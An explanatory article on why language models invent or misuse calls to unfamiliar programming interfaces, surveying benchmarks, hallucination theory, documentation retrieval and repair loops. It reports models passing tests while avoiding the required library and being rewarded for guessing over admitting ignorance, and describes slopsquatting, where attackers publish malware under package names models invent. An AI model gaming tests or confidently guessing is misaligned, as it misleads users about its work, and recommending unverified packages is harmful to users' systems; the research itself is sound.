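# Why language models fail on programming interfaces missing from their training data, and how compile-and-repair loops compensate

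## What does it mean for an API to be absent from a model's training data?

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write programs from very large collections of existing code and text. Their programs use functions that other people have written for tasks such as reading files, drawing charts or storing data with a cloud service. Models usually handle popular collections of these functions well, but when the training data barely covered a collection, they often call functions that do not exist or call real ones incorrectly. A common remedy is the compile-and-repair loop, in which software checks the model's code with a compiler, returns the error messages to the model, and repeats until the code passes or the attempts run out.

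How much of the trouble comes from missing training data depends on what counts as missing, and outsiders can rarely look.

### Libraries, signatures and compilers

A library is a body of code that other programs can use. Its API (application programming interface) is the set of functions, types and rules through which they use it; services and devices have APIs too. Take pandas, a Python library for working with tables. If `prices` is a table, the line

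`prices.isin([10, 20])`

calls the pandas function `isin` and produces a table of the same shape, with "true" wherever an entry equals 10 or 20 and "false" everywhere else. A programmer can write this line without any idea of how pandas does the work. What the programmer does need is the signature: the function's name, its parameters with their types, and the type it returns. Here the name is `isin`, the one parameter takes a list or something like it, and the result is another table. Write `is_in`, or pass a bare number in place of the list, and the call fails.

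A new version of a library may add, rename or remove functions, or change their signatures. In 2023, for instance, pandas 2.0 removed `append`, which years of published code had used to add rows to a table. That code still runs on older versions but fails on 2.0 and later.

A compiler translates a program into a form the computer can run, but first checks that the program obeys the rules of its language. The type checker, which may be part of the compiler or a separate tool, checks that each value is of the kind the signature asks for. Rust, a language with strict rules, does all this before the program starts. Python ordinarily does not, so a misspelled `isin` causes an error only when the running program reaches that line. *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) treats the checking phase as a function that takes program text and returns a yes-or-no verdict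 and, if the verdict is no, a message explaining the error, called a diagnostic.

### What the weights hold and what the prompt supplies

A model writes code one token at a time, where a token is a word, a fragment of a word or a symbol. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and the code so far. The software draws one token, appends it, and repeats the step until the model produces an end marker. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues point out that these tokens can form any string, and that nothing in the procedure confines the output to valid programs. The model can therefore produce function names that don't exist. Real names become likely because they appeared in the training data, often many thousands of times.

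A model's output probabilities depend on its weights and its prompt. The weights are billions of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. The prompt is what the user or the surrounding software supplies for a given request, such as the task, a page of documentation, a project file, or an error message. An API that is missing from the weights can still be present in the prompt. Looking up documentation and returning compiler errors both work by adding text to the prompt.

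An early experiment by Zan, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *When Language Model Meets Private Library*, showed how closely the knowledge in a model's weights can depend on names. They took 101 programming problems for pandas and renamed parts of the library without changing what the functions did. For example, `pandas` became `monkey`, `dataframe` became `knowledgeframe`, and `isin` became `iscontain`. The single-attempt success rate of Codex 12B, an OpenAI model from 2021, fell from 18.88% to 1.47%, even though its training data had covered everything about handling tables in Python except the new names. Codex is now very old, and a current model might well cope better with the renaming.

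### Five kinds of absence

The clearest case is a private library, which a company builds for internal use and, for reasons of security or function, releases without publishing either the code or the manual. A model's weights then contain nothing specific about the library. The model has still learned the programming language, common naming habits, and public libraries that solve similar problems, and the company can put its own documentation into the prompt. The resemblance to public code is limited, though, because in-house libraries often use an organisation's own data structures and conventions, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *To See is Not to Master*.

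Other libraries are public but came out after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Their documentation is on the web, so a model with a search tool can fetch it. The model may also have seen similar libraries in training. Zhang and colleagues built two sets of test problems on libraries first released in June 2024: ndonnx, for building machine-learning models in a format called ONNX, and numba-cuda, for programming Nvidia's graphics chips from Python. But the ndonnx functions `asarray`, `multiply` and `where` share their names with functions in NumPy, Python's standard library for numerical work, and numba-cuda continues a component that Numba, an older public library, had included for years.

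When an API has changed since the training cutoff, the training data still covers the old version, which is accurate except where the API changed. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues built the UpdatedAPI benchmark for this case from recently changed Rust libraries. Each task asks for a small command-line program that needs a recently updated function. *GitChameleon* (2024) tests a different problem, with 116 Python tasks that each require a particular version of a popular library. Most of those versions fall inside the tested models' training window, so a model may have learned the right version along with several others and has to pick the right one. The later *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) gives the model the problem, some starter code and the dependency information, then runs hidden tests on the answer. Failure on such a task is weak evidence that the API was absent from the training data.

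Rarity is a matter of degree. In *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) wrote 622 tasks that each require one call to an Amazon or Microsoft cloud service. They counted a call as valid if it fitted a stub, an empty function with the right signature. OpenAI's GPT-4o (May 2024 version) produced a valid call 93.66% of the time for functions with more than 100 public uses, 78.67% for those with 11 to 100, and 38.58% for those with ten or fewer. For a rare function, the model has at most a handful of examples, though it can also extend the naming pattern of better-known functions in the same service, correctly or not. The lowest band starts at zero uses, so it includes new functions as well as older, little-used ones.

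Finally, an API may be undocumented, whatever the library's age or owner. Source code or a compiler may still reveal the signature, but rules that the signature does not express are harder to recover. For example, `ndonnx.multiply` takes two inputs and fails unless at least one is an ndonnx array. The documentation states this rule, but the parameter list, `(x1, x2)`, does not. Without the documentation, a model would have to find the rule in the source code or a working example, or run the call and see it fail. A private library with a good manual may well be easier to use than a public library without one.

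### Why outsiders can only infer coverage

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the minimum content of a summary, which does not require providers to list individual libraries. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions "technical documentation" and "source code" within more than 10 trillion tokens of text, and names one large public dataset, the web archive Common Crawl. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions specialised datasets from GitHub and HuggingFace, without saying which. According to AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a continuing review, 80 summaries have been found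 and another 46 models that need one appear to have none. The review grades both the OpenAI and Anthropic summaries D+ for usefulness.

Two disclosures make it even harder to infer whether an API was in a model's training data. OpenAI generates synthetic examples for areas where specialised training data is scarce, and it lists coding among the uses, so a library with almost no public code could still have decent coverage. Both companies may also train on the coding sessions of users whose settings allow it, which could bring in code that calls a private library, though nobody outside the companies can say how often this happens.

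Researchers therefore use proxies, most commonly the release date. If a library came out after the model's cutoff, they treat it as unseen. But a model can have more than one cutoff date. On its page for *Claude Fable 5.1*, Anthropic defines a "reliable knowledge cutoff" as the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable, and gives February 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5. In *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, it gives July 2025 as the end of the same model's training data. A library released between those dates may or may not be in the training data. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) found that effective cutoffs often differ drastically from the reported ones and vary among the sources within one training set.

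*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested models' declared training cutoffs by asking them 1,713 questions about news events, ordered by date, and looking for sudden drops in accuracy. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B dropped at September 2023, ten months before its declared cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy dropped twice, at February 2023 and at December 2024. Sonnet 4 declined to answer nearly half the questions from the period between those drops, so the first may partly reflect refusals rather than missing knowledge. Because the questions covered only news, the models' coverage of code may end at different dates.

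A release date also stops being evidence of absence once models are trained on later data. In 2022 Zan and colleagues could treat TorchData, a library for loading training data, as private because it had appeared after their base model's data ended in October 2021 and no code on GitHub used it. By 2026 Zhang and colleagues rejected TorchData as a test because most modern models have later cutoffs. Their own two libraries already have the same problem with the newest models, since Anthropic's *Models overview* lists June 2026 as the cutoff for its whole current line-up, but the models they tested are older. For Llama 3.1, Pęzik and colleagues estimate a cutoff of October 2023, safely before June 2024. For one version of DeepSeek-V3 they place the last drop in July 2024, a month too late, though the library versions in the tests date from December 2025 and February 2026 and so include later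 changes.

A second proxy is the number of public repositories (project folders on sites such as GitHub) that use a language or library. Researchers have used it for the rare language Idris and for deliberately odd "esoteric" languages. The count is easy to obtain and good enough when the numbers differ by a factor of a thousand. But a repository can hold ten lines or a million, or be a copy of another, and model developers filter the code they collect. To train Codex, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, 2021) started with 179 gigabytes of distinct Python files from 54 million repositories, then removed files that looked machine-generated or had very long lines, which left 159 gigabytes. Few developers now publish this much detail. A repository count also doesn't show which functions of a library people use.

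Counting public uses of each function is a more direct way to estimate how often a model saw it in training. Jain and colleagues searched The Stack v2, one of the largest open collections of code for training, for definitions and calls with the same name as each cloud function. Matching by name can pick up unrelated functions, and it misses tutorials that explain a function in prose. Applying the counts to GPT-4o also assumes that its secret training set resembles an open one. StarCoder2, a family of open models, did train on The Stack v2 and shows the same pattern. Its 15-billion-parameter version fell from 88.78% valid calls on frequent functions to 24.72% on rare ones. This is a fair reason to trust the counts as a rough way to separate frequent functions from rare ones, even for closed models.

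### Compile rate, functional correctness and pass@k

The compile rate is the share of a model's programs that the compiler accepts. Functional correctness is the share that pass the task's tests, which run each program on chosen inputs and check its results against the correct ones. The two rates can be close. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues found that when Claude Opus 4.8 attempted the UpdatedAPI tasks without compiler feedback, 48.3% of its programs compiled and 43.3% passed the tests. Python has no comparable compile step, so Zhang and colleagues also count programs that finish without raising an error.

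Chen and colleagues argued for evaluating generated code with tests rather than against a reference solution, because very different programs can do the same job. But tests check only the outcome, so a model can pass them without using the target library. Zhang and colleagues noticed this on some of their tasks, where models wrote equivalent code from scratch.

Because the software draws tokens at random, the same prompt can yield a working program once and a broken one the next time. The usual measure, pass@k, is the estimated chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes all tests. Chen and colleagues compute it by generating a larger number n of programs for each problem, counting the c that pass, and averaging over problems:

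$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The denominator, $\binom{n}{k}$, is the number of ways to choose k programs from the n. The numerator is the number of ways to choose k from the failures alone. Their ratio is the chance that k programs drawn at random are all failures.

Suppose a model writes ten programs for a problem and two pass. Five programs can be chosen from the ten in 252 ways, and 56 of those selections contain only failures. So pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78, while pass@1 is 2/10, or 0.2. Chen and colleagues warn that estimating pass@5 from pass@1 as 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵, which gives 0.67, is biased. This method amounts to putting each program back before drawing the next, and its estimates are too low on average.

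A high pass@k can overstate how useful a model is in practice, because someone still has to find the program that works. Codex solved 28.8% of Chen and colleagues' problems with one sample and 70.2% with a hundred, but the second figure assumes that tests are available to identify a correct program. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) adds that, for the formula to apply, n should be reasonably large relative to k and the samples must be independent draws from the same prompt. A compile-and-repair loop breaks the second condition because each attempt depends on the errors of the last. Success within five rounds of repair is therefore not the same measure as pass@5, even though both allow five programs.

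## Why do models invent calls, and what forms do the mistakes take?

A library's developer chooses its function names, the order of their parameters and the form of their results, and many of these choices are arbitrary. A function that sorts a table, for example, could be called `sort`, `sort_values` or `order_by`. If the training data covered the library well, the model favours the right name. Otherwise, it still has to produce some token after the dot, and the most probable one usually comes from a similar library that the data did cover.

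### How habits carry over from one library to another

Polars is a Python library for tables that does much the same job as pandas but came out more than a decade later. Current models have probably seen plenty of polars code. Suppose, though, that a model had seen none, and that a user asked it to sort a polars table, `prices`, with the most expensive items first. The correct line is

`prices.sort("price", descending=True)`

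whereas the same job in pandas takes

`prices.sort_values("price", ascending=False)`

In the model's training data, a table, a dot and a request to sort led to `sort_values` many thousands of times, so that name gets most of the probability. Once the model has written `sort_values("price",`, the most likely continuation is `ascending=False`. Pandas also labels every row, and because the labels stay with their rows during a sort, pandas programmers often add `.reset_index(drop=True)` to renumber them. The model adds it too, although polars has no such labels. The last two mistakes follow from the first, but correcting only the name would leave a parameter and a function that polars does not have.

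Jain and colleagues describe the same snowball effect in code for cloud services, where the lines after a call to an invented function process a response that the service would never send.

The analogy often gives the right answer. For example, `head` and `mean` work in both libraries. Sometimes the name is off by one character, as with the pandas function `isin`, which is `is_in` in polars. In other cases, the name exists in both libraries but means different things. In polars, `filter` keeps the rows that meet a condition, while in pandas it selects rows or columns by their labels.

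Zan and colleagues found that Codex failed almost completely once they renamed parts of pandas. They also tried adding the right function's name, signature and a one-sentence description to the prompt. For CodeGen, a much smaller model with 350 million parameters, this raised the success rate on the renamed pandas from 0.95% to 2.14%, and on a similarly renamed NumPy from 5.15% to 9.47%. The experiment probably overstates the difficulty of a real private library, because its names were deliberately arbitrary, such as `knowledgeframe` for a table, whereas a company's developers usually pick descriptive names.

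### Facts that appear only once in training

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives a statistical reason why models produce false statements even when their training data contains none. The argument concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from rules, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. For simplicity, it assumes that every training document is true and contains at most one such fact, that the documents are independent draws from the same source, and that the model generates text without a prompt.

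The first step is to estimate how many facts the training data missed. Suppose a toy training set has ten function calls, in which one function appears five times, another three times, and two more once each. If we set aside one call at a time and check whether its function still appears among the other nine, it does for eight of the calls but not for the two whose functions appeared only once. So a reasonable estimate is that two in ten future calls will use a function that the training set lacks. Alan Turing devised this method, now called the Good–Turing estimate, which treats the share of unseen cases as about equal to the share of observations that occurred exactly once.

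A calibrated language model gives facts about the probability with which they occur in real text, just as it rains on about 30% of the days for which a calibrated forecaster predicts a 30% chance of rain. Training a model to predict text pushes it towards calibration. A model that could only repeat the four functions in the toy example would be overconfident about them, because a fifth of real calls use something else. A calibrated model must therefore put about a fifth of its probability on calls it has never seen. It can't distinguish the real ones from the false ones, so if false candidates vastly outnumber real ones, nearly all of that fifth goes to false calls.

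Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to models that receive a prompt and may answer "I don't know". In their version each prompt has one correct answer, which chance picks from a list of equally plausible ones, independently of the answers to all other prompts. Let N be the number of training examples, and let sr, the singleton rate, be the number of prompts that appear exactly once with a real answer, divided by N. Let E be the smallest number of plausible wrong answers that any prompt has, and let δ measure how far the model is from calibration. Then, with a probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate satisfies

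$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Suppose that 100 million training examples each pair a task with the function that performs it, that 20 million of the tasks appear only once, and that every task has 1,000 plausible wrong function names. For a perfectly calibrated model, the bound is 0.2 − 0.002 − 0.015 − 0, so at least 18.3% of its answers are wrong. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated method does nearly this well, with an error rate of at most 20.1% in this example. With only 10,000 examples, the 0.015 term would rise to about 0.90, so the bound is useful only for large training sets.

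API names only partly fit these assumptions. In Jain and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o made valid calls to nearly four in ten of the rarest functions. If the right name were one of a thousand equally likely candidates, a model that had never seen it would succeed about once in a thousand tries. Some of those functions had a few public uses, but much of the success probably comes from names that follow a pattern, such as `delete_message` for a function that deletes a message. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for errors on systematic facts, which a model can derive from rules. Their argument therefore covers only the arbitrary parts of an interface, such as an odd parameter name or the order of two arguments of the same type.

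The once-seen argument also does not explain errors on facts that appeared many times in the training data. GPT-4o still failed on about a fifth of the functions with 11 to 100 public uses. Kalai and Vempala discuss a similar puzzle, in which models invent titles of scientific articles even though most real titles appear in many places. They suggest that models may lack the capacity to store all the titles.

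The bound is too optimistic in another respect, because it assumes that users ask about each function about as often as the training data mentioned it. A programmer at a company with a private library asks about that library often, and the error rate on those requests can be far higher than the average in the theorem.

A model can also avoid error by answering "I don't know". The theorem applies to base models, which have learned only to predict text. Developers then train them further to follow instructions and answer questions, and this training can teach them to admit what they don't know. Kalai and colleagues think it does so too rarely because most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. SWE-bench, which tests whether models can repair bugs in real software, has the same effect because a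 program that leaves out the unknown call fails the tests, as does a program with an invented one.

An experimental follow-up, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), found that making models overconfident about well-learned facts reduced their rate of false statements, which supports the role of calibration.

### How much of the failure documentation removes

If models invent calls because they lack information, then supplying the information should prevent most of the errors. Jain and colleagues tested this on their cloud-service tasks, which they call CloudAPIBench. Without help, StarCoder2-3B, a small open model from 2024, wrote a valid call in 41.80% of all tasks. They then put information about the right function in the prompt, in varying amounts:

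| Information in the prompt | Average length (tokens) | Valid calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 41.80% |
| Name of the function | 36 | 52.73% |
| Name and list of arguments | 53 | 86.82% |
| Full documentation | 685 | 88.75% |

So even a small model could write nearly nine in ten of these calls validly once it had the name and the argument list. The name alone helped much less, which suggests that many of the original failures involved the arguments. But a valid call only has to fit the signature, so these figures do not measure whether the argument values were sensible.

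In practice, software first has to find the right page of documentation. Jain and colleagues had the model write a trial call and used that call as a search query. They set the search engine to return the right page half the time. For GPT-4o, the share of valid calls to rare functions rose from 38.58% to 47.94%. For common functions it fell from 93.66% to 54.63%, because pages about the wrong function caused mistakes in calls that the model would otherwise have got right.

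Looking up documentation only when necessary worked better. The software kept the trial call if the function existed and the model had given every token of its name a probability of at least 0.8. Otherwise it fetched documentation and asked the model again. GPT-4o then made valid calls to 55.43% of the rare functions and 94.15% of the common ones, and its overall rate rose from 66.40% to 74.60%. The threshold is useful because, in several models, calls with more probable names were also more often valid. A low probability can therefore be a sign of an invented call even when the text of the answer expresses no doubt.

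GPT-4o dates from 2024. Newer models have more recent training data, but they still fail when an interface has changed. More than half of the programs that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote without feedback for the updated Rust libraries did not compile, though invented calls were not necessarily the cause.

### The forms of the mistakes

*An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) connects library mistakes with the errors that Python raises. A missing library causes a `ModuleNotFoundError`, a missing function an `AttributeError` or `ImportError`, and a nonexistent parameter or a value of the wrong type a `TypeError`. Other mistakes cause no error at all. The polars table from above can illustrate most of them:

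| Mistake | Example | Usual result in Python |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent function | `prices.sort_values("price")` | `AttributeError` |
| Wrong argument | `prices.sort("price", ascending=False)` | `TypeError` |
| Outdated call | `prices.groupby("shop")`, now `group_by` | `AttributeError` |
| Missing setup or conversion | `pl.col("price")` without `import polars as pl` | `NameError` |
| Wrong assumption about behaviour | Expecting `group_by` to sort the groups, as pandas does | No error |
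| Invented package | Installing a plausible package that nobody has published | Installation fails |
| Avoiding the library | Sorting the rows with ordinary Python code | No error |

The same mistake can have different causes. A model writing polars code may use `groupby` because it learned an old version of the library, or because pandas uses that name.

**Nonexistent functions.** In *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models*, Zhuo, He and colleagues (2025) removed either a function's name or its arguments from code in Python and Java files from GitHub and had a model fill the gap. They tested StarCoder-7B, an open model, and a 2024 version of GitHub Copilot that ran on GPT-4. Two annotators classified the answers that differed from the original code. When Copilot had to supply a function name, 33% of its differing answers in Python and 29% in Java named functions that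 don't exist. StarCoder's shares were 40.9% and 34.6%. The rates among all calls are lower, because these percentages exclude answers that matched the original code. About a quarter of Copilot's differing function names were acceptable alternatives.

A program uses a web service by sending a request to an address, so a wrong address is the equivalent of a nonexistent function. *Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation* (2025) tested models on 395 tasks for Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack, without any documentation in the prompt. Among the open models that produced runnable code, such as StarCoder2 and Code Llama, between 14% and 39% of the programs used an address that the service does not have, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. All four services are popular, so these models had probably seen many of the addresses in training.

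**Wrong arguments.** In the same web tests, GPT-4o wrote a fully correct request 60% of the time. This rose to 77% when the prompt included the right address, but the other 23% of requests still failed. Between 6% and 31% of the open models' arguments were ones the service does not accept, compared with 5% of GPT-4o's. Models also leave arguments out. In Zhuo and colleagues' Java sample, for example, a model called `setPrivateDataDirectorySuffix` with the suffix but without `appContext`, the required second argument. Such omissions made up 29% of Copilot's differing answers for Python arguments and 15% for Java.

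Their Java sample also contains a good example of an arbitrary name. The developers of an Android app had stored a list of menu titles as `navigation_main_titles`, but the model referred to it as `navigation_main_menu_titles`. The invented name describes the list at least as well as the real one, so the model could only have determined the right name from the app's own files.

**Outdated calls.** Before removing a function, library developers often mark it as deprecated, which means that it still works but programmers should stop using it. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2024) measured how often models from CodeGen to GPT-3.5 completed code with deprecated Python functions. Of the completions that used either the old function or its replacement, 25–38% used the old one. This share rose to 70–90% when the surrounding code was old. A model may thus have learned both versions and still follow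 the style of the surrounding code.

One of the deprecated functions was `torch.lstsq`, which solves least-squares problems in the machine-learning library PyTorch. Its replacement, `torch.linalg.lstsq`, takes the two matrices in the opposite order. If a model updates the name but keeps the old order, and both matrices are square and the same size, the program runs and returns the solution to a different problem.

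A model can name a real component but import it from the wrong place. In *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026) examined 100 Python files that Mistral and DeepSeek models had written with LangChain, AutoGen and CrewAI, three fast-changing frameworks for building AI applications. They found 228 errors in the import statements, the lines that load libraries, and 93 of these (40.8%) were of this kind. GPT-5.2 made the same mistake when they asked it for a LangChain program that answers questions about a PDF file. Its choice of components was suitable, but three of its import statements did not fit the current version because LangChain's developers had moved the components.

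Models may also mix outdated calls with current ones. In *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026), a study of updated APIs, this happened in 12.3% of the programs that failed to adopt an update.

**Missing setup or conversion.** Many functions work only after some preparation, such as loading a library, opening a connection or converting data into the library's own format. The simplest omission is the import statement. Majdoub and colleagues found 79 cases in 54 of their 100 files, including programs that used parts of AutoGen without importing it. Conversions are harder to get right because the function's signature may not mention them. For example, a model that called the ndonnx function `multiply` like its NumPy equivalent would pass two ordinary arrays, and the call would fail.

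Models also make the opposite mistake and add redundant calls. In one of Zhuo and colleagues' examples, a model called `initialize()` after `loadNow()`, which had already done the initialisation. Such redundant steps accounted for 7% of Copilot's differing answers for Python function names and 12% for Java.

**Wrong assumptions about behaviour.** A call can match a function's signature and still do the wrong job. Zhuo and colleagues describe a program that had to measure the length of vectors. The model used NumPy's `np.abs`, which removes the minus sign from each component, instead of `vx.magnitude`. For the vector (3, −4), `np.abs` gives (3, 4), while the length is 5. Real functions that served the wrong purpose made up 25% of Copilot's differing function names in Python and 22% in Java.

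*Toward Interactive Understanding of Code APIs* (2026) studied this problem in newer models by having them explore a set of functions and work out what they really did. Among the failures of the three strongest models, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, only 0.7% involved a hallucination. In 43.3%, the model settled on an explanation that contradicted examples it had seen. Another AI system, Claude Code, categorized the failures, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, but the gap is very large. When a model can examine an interface directly, invented names seem to matter much less than wrong beliefs about what the functions do.

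### Invented packages

Developers publish libraries as packages for others to install. Most Python packages are on a public registry called PyPI, and most JavaScript packages are on one called npm. Anyone can publish a package on either registry under an unused name. If a model tells a user to install a package that does not exist, the installation normally just fails. But an attacker can find out which names models tend to invent and publish harmful code under them, a practice known as slopsquatting.

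Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated a study that Joseph Spracklen and colleagues had published in 2025. Spracklen and colleagues collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models released in 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages in the commercial models' answers did not exist, and 21.7% of those in the open models' answers. Churilov gave the same roughly 40,000 programming questions to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the package names against the live registries:

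| Model | Invented share of package mentions |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% |

GPT-4 Turbo, the best model of 2024, had scored 3.59%, so commercial models had made no visible progress on this measure in about two years. DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, had caught up with them. The models answered without searching the web or checking the registries, and GPT-5.4-mini ran with minimal reasoning, so a coding agent that installs and runs its own code may do much better. The questions also covered ordinary programming rather than unfamiliar interfaces. The models invented more when answering questions written by a language model than when answering questions from Stack Overflow, perhaps because the Stack Overflow questions were closer to the training data.

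All five models invented the same 104 package names. Independent random guesses would rarely coincide like this, but guesses by analogy would, because the models are trained on much the same public text. More than half of the shared names differ from a real package name by a single character. Others follow a misleading convention. For example, programs that use the web framework Ember import parts of it under names such as `@ember/service`. Models output these as package names, although Ember ships the parts inside its main package.

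Python has a similar trap, because the name in an import statement can differ from the name of the package. Programmers write `import PIL` to use a popular image library, but they have to install `pillow`. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer and flagged suspicious package names in their answers. Half of these names, including `pil` and `faiss`, belonged to low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. These packages install successfully, so no error message warns the user. Outright attacks seem to be less common. Churilov found that about 1% of the invented names had been registered within six months, and that at least 23 packages suggested by the models had once contained malware, which the registries had since removed.

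A prompt can also cause the mistake by mentioning a package that does not exist. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave 17 models twelve prompts of this kind for npm, and ten of the twelve misled at least 16 of the models.

The balance between invented packages and invented functions depends on the programming language. *XREPOTEST* (2026) had models write tests for existing software projects and classified the APIs they invented. In Ruby and PHP, more than 76% were nonexistent libraries. In Go, 71.2% were nonexistent functions in real packages, and this share rose to 85.9% when the prompt included more of the project's code. The extra code largely stopped the models from inventing Go packages but was less effective at stopping them from inventing functions.

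### Avoiding the library

A model can also solve the task without the unfamiliar library, using tools it has seen more often, as Zhang and colleagues noticed. Few studies have measured how often this happens, partly because ordinary tests do not detect it. A program may even contain the required function's name without calling the function. In an example from *When LLMs Lag Behind*, the prompt specified a new NumPy function, `unique_values`, but GPT-4o-mini used the name for a variable.

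## Does documentation or extra training supply what is missing?

GPT-4o-mini used `unique_values` as a variable name even though its prompt contained the full documentation for the function of that name, so supplying facts about an interface doesn't guarantee that a model will use them. Developers can supply those facts by putting documentation into the prompt or by training the model further on the library.

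### How software chooses documentation for the prompt

A large library's manual is usually too long to paste into every prompt, so software selects a few passages for each request. Researchers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The steps below use the settings of *NovelAPIBench* (2026), a test of how models learn new APIs:

1. The software cuts the documentation into overlapping chunks of up to 512 words.
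2. An embedding model converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts about similar subjects get similar vectors.
3. When a request arrives, the same embedding model converts it into a vector too.
4. The software finds the five chunks whose vectors are most similar to that of the request.
5. It adds those chunks to the prompt, and the coding model writes the program.

Zan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Private-Library-Oriented Code Generation with Large Language Models*, modelled their version on programmers, who first look for suitable functions in the manual and then work out how to call them. Retrieval can fail at either stage.

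### Finding the right functions

Zhang and colleagues measured both kinds of failure on two recent libraries, ndonnx and numba-cuda. Experienced programmers wrote 169 tasks for ndonnx (NdonnxEval) and 187 for numba-cuda (NumbaEval), with about nine tests per task. A typical ndonnx task needs four or five of the library's 179 functions, and a typical numba-cuda task needs about seven of that library's 725.

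The simplest of the three retrieval methods fetched ten functions per task. The other two, EpiGen and CAPIR, had the model split the task into smaller steps and searched separately for each. The best result was only 22.94% of the required functions on NdonnxEval and 10.36% on NumbaEval, where the simplest method found 3.87%. One likely reason is that requests describe the result the user wants rather than the individual functions listed in a manual. For example, a request to multiply an array by a constant doesn't mention that the array first needs converting, so the conversion function is not an obvious match.

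With so little of the right material in the prompt, retrieval had mixed effects. The simplest retrieval method raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's pass@1 on NdonnxEval from 23.37% to 28.40%, but lowered DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's from 20.36% to 14.97%.

Retrieval did more damage on ordinary programming tasks, which need neither library. Zhang and colleagues kept the search on while three small models attempted HumanEval, a standard set of short Python problems. Pass@1 fell by between 10 and 32 percentage points, depending on the model, the method and the manual. One task was to check whether a dictionary's keys were all lower case or all upper case. The search returned a numba-cuda function that copies data to a graphics card, and Llama-3.1-8B wrote a graphics-card program that failed every test. Always-on retrieval is a harsh test, however. A lookup that runs only when the model's confidence is low, like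 the one Jain and colleagues built for cloud services, should avoid much of this harm.

### Using the right functions

Zhang and colleagues put the signature and description of every required function into the prompt, so that no search was needed. DeepSeek-V3, an open model from December 2024 with 671 billion parameters, improved only from 29.95% to 39.04% pass@1 on NumbaEval and from 27.22% to 37.87% on NdonnxEval. Even with five attempts per task, it solved fewer than half the tasks in either set.

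Some models gained much more. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, roughly a hundredth the size of DeepSeek-V3, rose from 23.37% to 52.60% on NdonnxEval and finished well ahead of the larger model. On NumbaEval it rose from 16.04% to 24.97%, about the same gain as DeepSeek-V3's.

With the perfect specifications, the share of ndonnx calls that named a nonexistent function fell from 26.27% to 1.58%, averaged over three small models. But the programs still contained, on average, only 46.87% of the functions the tasks required, up from 21.12%. A few of the missing functions may have been unnecessary, because a program can sometimes do the same job another way.

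Two failures by DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B show what can go wrong when the right information is in the prompt. One task was to multiply every element of an array by a constant, and the model wrote

`return ndonnx.multiply(x, gain)`

The prompt included the rule that one input must be an ndonnx array. It also included `asarray`, the function that creates such an array, but the model left out the conversion and the program failed.

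The other task was to divide one array by another and put a fallback value wherever the divisor was zero. The prompt gave the signature `where(cond, a, b)`, but the model wrote

`zero_denominator = ndonnx.where(y == 0)`

This call lacks two of its three arguments. NumPy's function of the same name accepts a condition alone, so the model was probably following NumPy. The model's next line called `ndonnx.where` correctly, with all three arguments. In both cases, running the program once would have produced an error message identifying the problem, but the experiment did not let the model revise its code.

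### When the documentation contradicts what the model learned

When a function has changed since a model was trained, the new documentation has to override the version the model learned. *When LLMs Lag Behind* tested this with 270 changes to Python libraries such as NumPy, SciPy and pandas. In 45 cases, the developers had deprecated or removed a function and recommended a replacement. In 128, they had changed a function's name, parameters or return type, and in the other 97, they had added a new function.

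The eleven models were several sizes of DeepSeek-Coder, CodeLlama and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, plus GPT-4o mini. Their knowledge ends before 2024, although some were released later. The researchers needed old models so that every change would postdate the training data, but the percentages are a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026.

Each model wrote a short program to demonstrate the changed function. The adoption rate is the share of programs in which the model at least tried to follow the change. The executable rate is the share of those programs that ran without an error in the right version of the library.

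| Information in the prompt | Adoption rate | Executable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Short note describing the change | 74.64% | 42.55% |
| Note and full documentation | 92.87% | 66.36% |

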